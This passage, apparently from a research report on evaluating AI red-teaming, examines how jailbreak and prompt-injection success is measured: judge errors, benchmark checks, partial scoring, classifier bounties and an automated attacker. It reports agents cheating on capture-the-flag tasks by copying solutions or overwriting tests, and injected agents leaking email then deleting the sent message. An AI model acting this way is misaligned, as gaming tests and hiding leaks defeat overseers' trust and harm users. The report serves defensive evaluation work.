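The paper reports that 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies were really harmful, which is 22%, but it prints 78% beside that count. The lower share seems more likely, because the paper also reports that replies became rarer at each higher level of harm. If so, nearly four in five of the replies that the StrongREJECT judge counted as successes in this sample were not really harmful.

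In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a widely used open-source tool that runs stored attacks on a model. Most of Garak's built-in judges follow fixed rules. The researchers scored about 23,000 replies from three models twice, once with Garak's judges and once with a language model, Grok 4.1. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six.

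The researchers used another language model, GPT-5.2, as the reference to estimate which judge was right. Across the 22 categories, Grok agreed with it 89% of the time and Garak's judges 72%. One of the researchers also labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. The 89% may somewhat overstate Grok's accuracy, because two language models are likely to share some mistakes. In one category Garak's judge agreed with GPT-5.2 only 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The judge's rule and GPT-5.2 probably used nearly opposite definitions of success there, which would explain the 2% better than random errors would.

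Garak's rules did better than Grok in four of the 22 categories. Replacing 17 of the rule-based judges gave 89.9% accuracy, compared with 89.3% from replacing them all. Fixed rules can work well when success means reproducing a particular string.

In September, Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The first set has 400 replies, including refusals. The second has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, with refusals removed and 73 labelled as successes. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five, a version of Qwen with 27 billion parameters and no safety training. JADES did best on both sets, with 92.3% accuracy and a 5.8% false-positive rate on the first, and 95.2% and 3.9% on the second. StrongREJECT came second and the HarmBench classifier also did well.

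A judge can have high accuracy and still count many failed attacks as successes. On the set without refusals, JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate, but its precision was only 64.7%. Its scores imply that it marked 85 replies as successes, of which 30 were failures. A judge that marked every reply as a failure would have been 78% accurate on this set.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Replies | Reference | Judges' accuracy |
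|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | 596 from HarmBench's validation set | Three people | 57% to 90% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | 2,746 that another judge had flagged, half of them harmful | People | Slightly over 50% on average |
| Erez and colleagues | About 23,000 from a scanner | A language model | 72% for rules, 89% for Grok |
| Mu | 400, including refusals | Three people | Up to 92% |
| Mu | 330, without refusals | People | Up to 95% |

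A judge's measured accuracy depends heavily on the replies it scores. The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's test and 88% accurate on Mu's first set. In Schwinn and colleagues' study, it was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unmodified requests and 58% accurate on a larger Gemma model's.

Selecting flagged replies explains much of the difference. Schwinn and colleagues kept the replies that one judge had flagged, and other judges are likely to make the same mistakes. The lack of obvious refusals can't be the only reason, because Mu's second set has no refusals either and several judges did well on it. Some of Schwinn and colleagues' attacks also produce garbled text, which is harder to judge than GPT-4o mini's fluent replies. Their labels may also have differed from the judges' criteria, since the researchers counted a willing but incorrect answer as harmful.

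The results for language models are easier to reconcile. Gao used small models with a short, untuned prompt, while Mu used a larger model with published scoring procedures. Together, the studies suggest that a language model can be a good judge, but that a tester needs to check the particular model and prompt on replies from the same test before relying on them.

### False successes over repeated tries

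Every extra try gives the judge another chance to accept a failure, and under best-of-K scoring one such mistake is enough.

Suppose a target never complies, and its judge wrongly accepts 2% of its replies. Over 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one false success is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 = 64%

A one-shot test of this perfectly safe target would give a success rate of about 2%, and a search with 50 tries per objective would give about 64%. The judge's errors alone would account for the 62-point gap. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 50 tries, the judge would need an FPR of about 0.1%, but the lowest FPR in Mu's comparison was 3.9%.

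Extra tries make missed successes matter less, because the judge has to recognise only one. If a judge recognises 65% of real successes and an attack works three times, the chance that the judge recognises at least one is about 96%. False successes matter more as the number of tries grows, so the reported rate tends to become too high.

This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge always wrongly marks replies to one objective in fifty as successes, and never does so for the others, the false success rate stays at 2% however many tries the attacker makes. Real judges probably fall between these two cases, so testers need to measure false successes per objective as well as per reply.

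Rahman and colleagues argue that long conversations protect their results from judge errors, and estimate that about 5% of their reported successes are spurious. But they count an objective as reached after a single verdict of "severe violation", and the judge can give up to 24 verdicts per objective. They put the chance of a false severe verdict at about 5%. If that applied independently to each of 24 replies, a target that never complied would still have a 71% chance of having each objective counted as reached. The real chance is probably lower, because the errors are unlikely to be independent, but their estimate of spurious successes leaves out most of these opportunities for error.

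### Attackers that exploit the judge

A live attacker can also steer towards the judge's mistakes, even unintentionally. If the feedback judge gives confident nonsense a high score, the attacker gets the same reward for it as for a real success, and the nonsense may be easier to get. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) makes the same point about any attack optimised against a judge with false positives.

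Its own results suggest that such an attacker can still make real progress. People checked the replies the judge had accepted, and the researchers used their labels to correct the success rate downward. The optimised attack's rate fell, especially against a well-defended model, but it still clearly beat the attack it was built on.

Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision on that attack's replies, which changed the order of the attacks. Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a prompt and tries again, up to 10,000 times per request, went from the highest success rate of the attacks they compared to the lowest. It doesn't use the judge's scores to write its prompts, so its false successes came from making so many tries.

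Multiplying by precision may have been too harsh on Best-of-N, because it treats every objective as if the judge had accepted only one reply. If the judge accepted several, there is a better chance that at least one was real. *All you need to break LLMs* uses a correction that allows for this:

corrected rate = average over objectives of 1 − (1 − precision)^(number of accepted replies)

If the judge's precision is 30%, an objective with one accepted reply counts as 0.30 of a success, and one with five counts as 0.83. The second figure can be too high, because the judge may have made the same mistake five times. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend collecting several accepted replies per objective instead of stopping at the first.

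There is less evidence that attackers get steadily better at fooling the judge as a search continues. Schwinn and colleagues compared replies from early and late in the searches and found that the judges' accuracy fluctuated or stayed flat, and that human ratings of harm didn't clearly rise. Both results are hard to interpret because the comparison includes only replies that a judge had already accepted.

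### Separate judges and human review

One remedy is a separate final judge, like the one Bullwinkel and colleagues used, but it helps only if it doesn't share the feedback judge's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues used the same model and criterion for both judges, so their results don't have this protection.

Judges make many of the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues tested each judge on replies that all the other judges had got wrong. For the three judges with complete results, accuracy fell from between 51% and 59% to between 17% and 30%. It would have stayed about the same if the judges' errors were independent. A majority vote among such judges therefore won't help much. In Erez and colleagues' test, a vote among three language models was slightly less accurate than the best model alone.

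*REPRO* (2026) shows why checking the results afterwards with another scoring rule isn't enough. Its automated attacker reached success rates of 100% with a Qwen3 judge guiding the search. The researchers rescored the successful attacks with the instructions from JailbreakBench and HarmBench and found no false positives. But they acknowledge that this can't show how many false successes remain, because the judge they were checking had steered the search.

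Human review of every claimed success is more convincing, and it takes little work when successes are rare. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) used one judge to build its test cases and another for the final results, and people checked equal numbers of claimed successes and claimed failures from each. They agreed with the first judge 94% of the time and with the final judge 98% of the time. All the errors were failures that the judge had marked as successes, so about 12% of the first judge's claimed successes in the sample were wrong, and about 4% of the final judge's.

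Reviewers who check only the claimed successes can't find the real successes that the judge missed. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, Gao's reviewers would have seen 18 replies and missed about 254 real successes. Testers also need to review a sample of the claimed failures. When a reviewer rejects a claimed success that ended a search early, the attacker should get the rest of its query budget.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target and attack method. This is the best protection against a misleading comparison, but it takes many labels. Estimating an FPR of around 5% to within three percentage points takes about 200 human-labelled failures, so a study with four targets and five attacks would need about 4,000. A study can use fewer labels by checking only the comparisons that its conclusions depend on.

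### State checks in AgentDojo

Many agent tests can be scored without judging any text. AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues and CAISI used, relies on state checks instead. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's objective, and each of the two has its own check (*AgentDojo*, 2024). If the objective is to send money to the attacker, the program checks whether the transfer happened, regardless of what the agent says about it.

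*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 such pairs. It also describes a control in which the agent receives the attacker's objective as an ordinary request from the user. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure under attack isn't evidence that it resisted.

A program gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same state, so its errors don't build up at random over repeated tries. But the program can still check the wrong thing. Some of AgentDojo's checks are very strict. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who wants copies of all the victim's unread emails. If the agent sends all but one of them, the attack counts as a failure. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a relaxed rate alongside the strict one, so that a transfer to the wrong account at least counts as an attempt. (How much credit such attempts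 deserve is a separate question.)

Other checks are too lenient. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) found one that looks only at whether the agent called a tool, so it records a success even if a security policy stops the tool from running. A live attacker would probably find a loophole like this, just as it finds the blind spots of a language-model judge.

The worst example comes from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, which counts an attack as successful if the agent uses a tool controlled by the attacker. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that the benchmark added these tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them. When they let GPT-4o choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, the success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. The check had correctly recorded that the agent used the tool,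 but in most cases this happened because of the benchmark, not the attack.

A low rate can mislead too. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) points out that an agent may avoid the attacker's objective because it resisted the injection, never opened the file that contained it, or couldn't do the user's task. Only the first is a sign of security. Testers can tell these cases apart by recording whether the agent saw the injected text and whether it completes the same task without an attack.

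A program can only partly check some objectives. In *ACEA* (2026), testers declare in advance what evidence would prove success, such as a particular secret appearing in the output. A program decides the outcome when it finds that evidence, and a language model scores whatever the declared evidence can't settle. If the target reveals a different secret, ACEA reports it separately and doesn't count it as a success.

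### A captured flag doesn't show how the agent got it

Capture-the-flag tasks use a state check to measure how well an AI agent can attack computer systems. The designers hide a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the agent succeeds if it submits the flag. A guess is almost never right, so the check has practically no false positives for whether the agent found the flag. But the test is meant to measure whether the agent can carry out the attack.

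*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 tasks. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. In 72.9% of these cases the record showed an attack on the target, and in another 10.9% people confirmed that the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning. The other 16.2% had neither kind of support. That share was 8.6% on the CTFTiny benchmark and 31.0% on Cybench.

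Counting only flags with evidence of an executed attack lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. It also changed the ranking, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the old and new orders. The corrected scores also depend on language models, because Milner and colleagues used Claude and GPT models to decide where in each record an attack took place. Security researchers checked a sample of 92 and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine, and with 86.7% of the verdicts that the agent had found the flag without demonstrating an attack.

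Other audits have found much less cheating on Cybench. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites one that found agents had looked up published solutions or overwritten tests in 16 of 464 successful attempts (3.4%). The results differ mostly because the audits use different definitions. Of the unsupported flags that Milner and colleagues found, 151 were exposed where the agent could read them, and only 17 came from memory or an outside source. Reading an exposed flag isn't cheating, but it doesn't show that the agent can carry out the attack.

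Looking up answers can still have a large effect when the agent has web access. *CTFusion* (2026) found 71 cheating attempts in the logs of one set of tests, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag directly. In a separate comparison, preventing cheating lowered GPT-4.1's success rate from 14.4% to 9.4%.

The owner of our shop wouldn't care how a customer got the discount code, because the leak is a problem either way. But a company testing whether a model can break into a network needs to know how the model found the flag, so it has to read the records as well as run the check.

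## How should partial success be scored?

Suppose the shop's discount code has eight characters, each a capital letter or a digit, and the assistant reveals the first four. A program that searches replies for the whole code will record a failure, while a judge that gives credit for progress might score the reply 0.5. Neither result describes the customer's position well. About 1.7 million codes remain possible, so the four characters are almost useless if the checkout locks after ten wrong guesses. If the assistant revealed seven characters, only 36 codes would remain, and ten guesses would find the right one more than a quarter of the time.

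Many test results fall between a refusal and a full success. A reply can be too vague to act on, leave out an essential step, or confidently give wrong instructions. An agent can complete three steps of a forbidden task and stop before the fourth. An attack success rate counts each of these as either a success or a failure, so some testers use finer-grained scores.

### Scores between 0 and 1

Souly and colleagues turn the StrongREJECT judge's three answers into one score. A refusal counts as 1 and anything else as 0, and the ratings for specific and convincing run from 1 to 5:

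score = (1 − refused) × [(specific − 1) + (convincing − 1)] ÷ 8

A refusal scores 0 whatever else the reply contains. A reply rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (1 + 3) ÷ 8 = 0.5.

The formula doesn't measure whether the answer is true. If the shop assistant invents a discount code and presents it confidently, the reply could score 1. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a judge that tries to fix this by checking whether each step of a reply is factually correct and relevant to the objective, and whether the steps come in a workable order. It then gives the reply one of five scores from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that some steps are right but the gaps are too large for the procedure to work reliably. However, checking correctness requires knowledge of the right answer, and a model that can't write a working procedure may fail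 to detect that one is broken.

JADES, the judge that did best in Mu's comparison, finds the sentences that bear on each of its weighted sub-questions and scores each answer on a five-level scale. With weights that add up to 1, the total is:

score = sum over sub-questions of (weight × score for that sub-question)

Mu explains that JADES uses published cut-offs at 0.25 and 0.75 to separate failed, partially successful and successful replies. A yes-or-no verdict uses only the lower cut-off, so partial successes count as successes.

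The weights can change the verdict. Suppose JADES splits the request for the staff code into what the code is (weight 0.7), how to enter it at the checkout (0.2) and when it expires (0.1). A reply that answers the last two perfectly but withholds the code scores 0.3, which counts as a successful attack in the yes-or-no verdict. If the code itself had a weight of 0.8, the same reply would score at most 0.2 and count as a failure.

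Even with the lenient cut-off, JADES gives lower success rates than the judges it was meant to replace. Chu and colleagues (2025), who developed JADES, used it to rescore five popular attacks on four models, and the rate for one attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 93% to 69%. Some of the lost successes were probably replies that looked compliant but answered little of the question. JADES's low false-positive rates in Mu's comparison support this, though one of the two sets of test replies came from the JADES developers and may reflect their assumptions about what counts as success.

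### Where to put the cut-off

Many judges score replies from 1 to 5, and testers then choose the lowest score that counts as a success. Wan and colleagues show that this choice can greatly change the success rate. One of the GPT-4o judges in their comparison rated the 1,040 replies on this scale. Counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5 gave 1.3%. About 34 of the 48 successes under the looser rule were replies rated 3 or 4.

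Counting only the top score is common, and TAP does so on its scale of 1 to 10. In this test, that cut-off agreed much less well with the human labels (0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than the looser cut-off did (0.65). But another GPT-4o judge, which scored the same replies from 0 to 10, gave rates between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cut-off Wan and colleagues tried, because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 10. Readers therefore need to see how the scores are distributed to tell how much a cut-off matters.

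A cut-off can also change which of two systems looks safer. Suppose system A fully answers two of ten objectives and refuses the other eight, while system B gives answers worth 0.4 out of 1 to all ten. A looks safer by average score, with 0.2 against B's 0.4. If only answers worth at least 0.5 count as successes, B looks safer, because the attacker succeeds on two objectives against A and none against B.

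| Counting rule | System A | System B | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of objectives scoring 0.5 or more | 20% | 0% | A |
| Share of objectives scoring 0.25 or more | 20% | 100% | B |
| Mean score | 0.2 | 0.4 | B |

The mean has no cut-off, but it still assumes that harm is proportional to the score. That might be about right for fake product reviews, since 40 reviews probably do about 40% as much harm as 100. It is badly wrong for the discount code, where nearly all the harm comes with the last few characters. If harm rises with the square of the score, A's two full answers do 2 units of harm and B's ten partial answers do 10 × 0.4² = 1.6, so A is worse again.

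Reporting the share of objectives the target didn't refuse separately from the average score on those objectives would make A and B easy to tell apart. If refusals score zero, the mean score is the product of these two numbers, which is 0.2 × 1.0 for A and 1.0 × 0.4 for B. A's developer needs to find out what is special about the two objectives A didn't refuse, while B's developer has a model that hardly ever refuses but isn't much use to an attacker yet. A more capable version of B could be far more dangerous even if its refusal behaviour stayed the same.

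A tester who has kept the scores can also plot the share of objectives that reach each possible cut-off. The curve for A is flat at 20% up to a score of 1, while the curve for B is at 100% up to 0.4 and zero above that. The area under each curve is the mean score, so the plot contains every row of the table.

### Agents that stop partway

Partial credit seems more natural for agents, because their tasks have steps that a program can check. AgentHarm, a benchmark by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), asks agents with simulated tools to carry out harmful tasks that take several steps. Each task has its own marking scheme, which consists mostly of hand-written checks, such as whether the agent called the right tool with the right details. The score is the share of the available credit that the agent earns:

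score = credit earned ÷ credit available

Andriushchenko and colleagues report refusals separately, along with the average score on tasks the agent didn't refuse. This helps distinguish an agent that refuses tasks from one that attempts them but fails.

Step-by-step credit can be misleading because the early steps of a harmful task are often innocent. Suppose an attacker wants the shop's assistant, which can now place orders, to open an account, add goods to a basket, fill in a delivery address and check out at the staff price. An agent that does the first three and refuses the fourth could score 0.75 without having done anything wrong. A marking scheme can give more credit to the harmful step, but someone has to decide how much.

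*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) instead grades each attempt by the agent's most severe action, on a scale from 0 to 6. A 0 means the agent did only what the user asked or refused the injected instruction, and ten harmless steps still score 0. A program reads the record of the test and grades each action on criteria such as whether it went outside its proper scope and whether it was reversible. The exception to scoring by the most severe action is a chain of actions that gets worse as it goes on, which gets a 6. For example, an agent gets a 6 if it emails private content to an outsider and then deletes the sent message, which hides the leak.

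On AgentDojo, this scale showed that a defence with an attack success rate of zero still let the agent take an action outside its proper scope. The yes-or-no check missed this because the attacker hadn't reached the stated objective. A panel of leading models also applied the scale and ranked attempts much as the program did, but the models shared a blind spot for the escalating chains, the most serious cases.

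### Anthropic's all-or-nothing standard

By contrast, Anthropic used a strict standard for success when it tested its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had to find a *universal* jailbreak, a single strategy that works on a whole set of forbidden questions. In the first test, described in Anthropic's February 2025 post *Constitutional Classifiers*, the set had ten questions, and an attack succeeded only if the model answered all of them in detail. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded.

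A week-long public demo followed, with eight questions about chemical weapons. An automated grader compared each reply with one from a model without safeguards and decided whether they shared enough detail. The success count depends heavily on the standard:

| Standard | Participants who met it | Share of the 13,960 who tried |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at least one question | 339 | 2.4% |
| Passed all eight questions | 4 | 0.03% |
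| Passed all eight with a universal jailbreak | 1 | 0.007% |

A count of two would also be defensible, because Anthropic judged another of the four jailbreaks borderline. That jailbreak needed substantial changes for some questions, and the participant supplied parts of one answer.

The grader gave participants much better feedback than a real attacker would get, since a real attacker could only check such an answer by trying it out. But it refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimates that a better grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions.

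In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a language model writes a list of criteria for each of eight questions. A reply passes if it meets at least half as many criteria as an undefended model's reply. The test therefore accepts partial answers to each question, although it looks all-or-nothing at the level of the jailbreak. Answers that the paper describes as comparable in detail to an undefended model's may contain only half the detail.

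The paper also counts *high-risk vulnerabilities*, which are attacks that pass more than five of the eight questions. Both counts are available for four versions of the safeguards:

| Safeguards | Queries sent by red-teamers | Attacks passing more than five questions | Attacks passing all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
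| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The stricter standard reduces the total from 21 attacks to 5 and changes the comparison between systems. The single classifier's rate of successful attacks per query was less than half the previous generation's by the looser count, but only about a quarter lower by the stricter one. That smaller difference rests on four successes against one, so it could easily be luck. A rare outcome is a poor basis for comparing defences, which is presumably why the paper uses the looser count as its main measure.

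The zeros also need careful interpretation, because experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### The jailbreak tax

An attack can get past a model's refusals and still make its answers worse. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) called this loss the *jailbreak tax*. It is hard to measure on dangerous questions, because few people can check the answers and testers don't want to publish them. So they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then applied eight jailbreaks. The tax is the share of the model's accuracy that disappears:

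jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy without safeguards

The tax varied a great deal between jailbreaks and reached 92% in the worst case.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports newer results for Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74.2% right normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another, so the tax was 56% for the first attack and 34% for the second. Those figures understate the damage because guessing among four options would score 25%. Measured from that baseline, the first attack removed about 85% of the model's ability and the second about half.

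Accounting for the tax can change which of two attacks scores higher. An attack that gets an answer 80% of the time with a tax of 56% keeps about 35% of the unguarded model's usefulness (0.80 × 0.44). One that gets an answer 60% of the time with a tax of 34% keeps about 40% (0.60 × 0.66), but it would score lower if any compliance counted as success.

Defenders shouldn't rely on the tax, though. According to the paper, it varies so much that attackers can probably find methods that reduce accuracy less. It may also be smaller for questions that need recall rather than long reasoning. And a percentage loss matters less as models improve, because a strong model that has lost a third of its accuracy may still be more useful to an attacker than an older model at full accuracy.

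### Harmless parts that add up

An attacker can collect an answer in pieces over several conversations, and even a judge that reads each conversation in full would miss it. Suppose a customer gets one item of the four-item guideline for the shop's discount code from each of four conversations. Every reply then scores 0.25. The mean is 0.25 and so is the best score, yet the customer now has everything on the list. A judge can catch this by pooling the replies before scoring them:

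combined score = items found in any reply ÷ items in the guideline

Telling whether two partially successful attacks revealed the same information is easy when responses are scored against a list of items. It is much harder with a single overall rating, since two responses rated 0.25 could contain the same information or different information.

In the public demo, for example, four participants finished with detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic counted only one clear universal jailbreak. The relevant count is four for someone worried about what a determined person could learn, but one is right for a developer who wants to know whether a single technique works across a whole subject. Such a technique can spread and work on questions nobody has tested.

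Pooling can overstate harm because almost any harmful project includes textbook facts. If a model supplies nine ordinary facts and refuses to give the tenth, the only one that is hard to find, its pooled score of 0.9 makes a successful refusal look like a serious failure. Testers can reduce this error by excluding items that anyone could find with a search engine or giving them little weight.

### What severity scales add

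Even a well-designed partial score measures only how much of the objective the attacker achieved, not how harmful the objective was. Complete instructions for petty fraud and complete instructions for making a nerve agent would both score 1.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that an attack success rate merges several quantities: how far the model complied, how severe the output is, what resources the attack took and how sensitive the result is to settings. They recommend reporting these separately, because a single figure would hide what each contributes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests eight open-weight systems with and without attacks, takes a step in this direction by scoring replies on two dimensions: *legitimization*, which, judging by its name, means presenting the harm as acceptable, and *enablement*, which means helping someone carry it out.

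The severity of a jailbreak became a political question in June 2026. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Anthropic called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and its exact severity remained in dispute. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains more generally that AI companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but contest their severity.

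That month, news outlets reported that the White House and Anthropic were developing a shared severity framework. The draft that appeared in early July came from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on it, and Anthropic says the government gave feedback.

The draft rates a jailbreak technique rather than a reply or a model. Anthropic gives each technique a score on four axes:

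- capability gain, or how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of it

The sum determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, the rating stays at CJS-0. Assessors can raise the calculated level but never lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other known jailbreaks, so the draft at least partly accounts for combined effects.

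Capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The draft assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw, even though its attack success rate would be the same.

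Adding the axes together can rank a technique that gives little capability gain above one that gives a lot. If each axis ran from 0 to 4, a technique with 4 for discoverability, ease and breadth but only 1 for capability gain would total 13. A technique with 4 for capability gain and breadth, 2 for ease and 0 for discoverability would total 10. Assessors could correct this by raising the second rating, but the result would then depend on their judgement rather than the formula.

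Averaging the levels can also mislead, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor is five, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 25 times as serious as a CJS-2, but one CJS-4 and one CJS-0 have the same average level as two CJS-2s. Reporting the number of findings at each level avoids this problem.

The White House and Anthropic have not since produced a joint standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models, but measuring what a model can do is a different task from rating a jailbreak. Work on rating severity has continued in industry. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for software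 vulnerabilities. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, its criteria include capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft.

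## Does either rate predict what real attackers achieve?

Severity ratings and success rates both describe what happened in a test. To find out whether they predict what real attackers achieve, a developer has to compare test results with attacks on the product in use. Anthropic published such a comparison in November 2026, along with other results from Anvil, an automated attacker built on Claude. Anvil runs many Claude sessions in parallel, and each one revises its messages based on the target's replies. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that Anthropic used Anvil to test safeguards against biological misuse, cyberattacks and leaks of a model's hidden reasoning. For the leaks, Anthropic also measured how often attempts succeeded in live traffic.

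### Replay, search and live traffic

Claude models produce some reasoning that users aren't meant to see. A competitor could train its own model on that reasoning, so people have a commercial motive to extract it. Anthropic's researchers chose maths, science and programming tasks, tried to make guarded models reveal their reasoning on them, and scored each leak by how complete it was. A leak counted as a success only above a preset threshold. They compared earlier and later versions of the safeguards in three ways:

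| Test | What it measures | Target | Earlier safeguards | Later safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static replay | Share of stored attacks that the safeguards missed | | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Adaptive attack | Requests Anvil needed before half its sessions succeeded | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Adaptive attack | The same | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Live traffic | Success rate of real extraction attempts | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
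| Live traffic | The same | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Every measure improved, including real attackers' success rate, which fell after the replay and adaptive results improved. This is more reassuring than a better replay score alone, because a filter can learn to block stored attacks and still fail against new ones, as PIGuard did in He and colleagues' tests. But the table has only two points in time for each measure, so it can't show how much the live rate should fall for a given gain in either test.

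The measures improved by very different amounts. The replay miss rate fell by 99%. If every request in the adaptive test had the same small chance of success, needing three times as many requests would mean the chance had fallen by about two-thirds. This conversion is rough because Anvil learns as it goes. The live rate fell by 56% for Opus 5 and by 100% for Fable 5.1.

Some of this difference is expected. Stored attacks never change, so a classifier that learns to recognise them can block nearly all of them at once. An adaptive attacker tries something else when it is blocked, so the classifier makes it send more requests but often doesn't stop it.

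The live rate also depends on who is attacking, so it can change while the safeguards stay equally strong. Suppose 80 casual attackers always fail and 20 skilled ones always succeed, for a live rate of 20%. If half of the casual attackers leave, the rate rises to 33%. If the skilled attackers leave instead, it falls to zero.

The 0% for Fable 5.1 could also hide a true rate of up to about 10% if it comes from only 30 attempts.

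The adaptive test was also a poor guide to which model real attackers would find harder. With the later safeguards, Anvil needed less than half as many requests against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5.5, yet the live rate was zero for Fable 5.1 and 8.1% for Opus 5. The use of Opus 5 rather than Opus 5.5 for the live figure may explain the mismatch. Still, nobody could have predicted these live rates from the adaptive results.

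Anthropic acknowledges that it made several other improvements to its protections in the same period, so it can't attribute the whole fall in live success to Anvil. To separate the effects, Anthropic could apply the new classifier to a random half of accounts, keep everything else the same, and compare how often extraction attempts succeeded in each half. Attackers with several accounts would blur the result, but it would be much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

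### Attacks that the developer doesn't notice

A live success rate can include only the attempts that a developer detects. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one way Anthropic looks for misuse. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, whether it refused the request, and how urgently a person should review the conversation.

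With Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It may catch less than 78% of actual misuse, because the stronger classifier misses some too. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't found.

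Missed attempts distort the live rate if successes are harder to detect than failures. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts and 20 succeed. A monitor that detects 90% of the failures but only half of the successes will record 72 failures and 10 successes, so the developer will report a rate of 12% instead of 20%.

False alarms can also lower the success rate. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a monitor with a true-positive rate of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1% will flag about 780 harmful conversations per million and about 9,990 harmless ones. A developer who counted every flagged conversation as an attempted attack would get a very low success rate, however well the safeguards worked. Scoring live traffic therefore requires a careful judge just as much as scoring a laboratory test does.

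### Anvil against human testers

Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, it announced that it had met its goal of building an automated tester that would beat the hundreds of participants combined. The human results came from bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. Anthropic ran its automated system on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 combinations. The system found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

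According to 凤凰网, Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average for the same number of requests, as well as at their best. Its lead therefore doesn't seem to come from making more attempts, which tends to raise the best result. The comparison still calls for caution because Anthropic set the goal, built the attacker and judged whether it had succeeded, at a time when developers had no agreed scale of severity.

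The human testers had found the biology classifiers very hard to beat. In one bounty, they spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, plus weaker ones for three others. Anvil found three universal jailbreaks that were more severe than the two best human candidates, on average and in the worst case.

In the cyber tests, Anvil took between half an hour and three and a half hours to get its first success in each of the 24 combinations of task and model. Most of the successes that the outside experts reported didn't meet Anthropic's strict definition.

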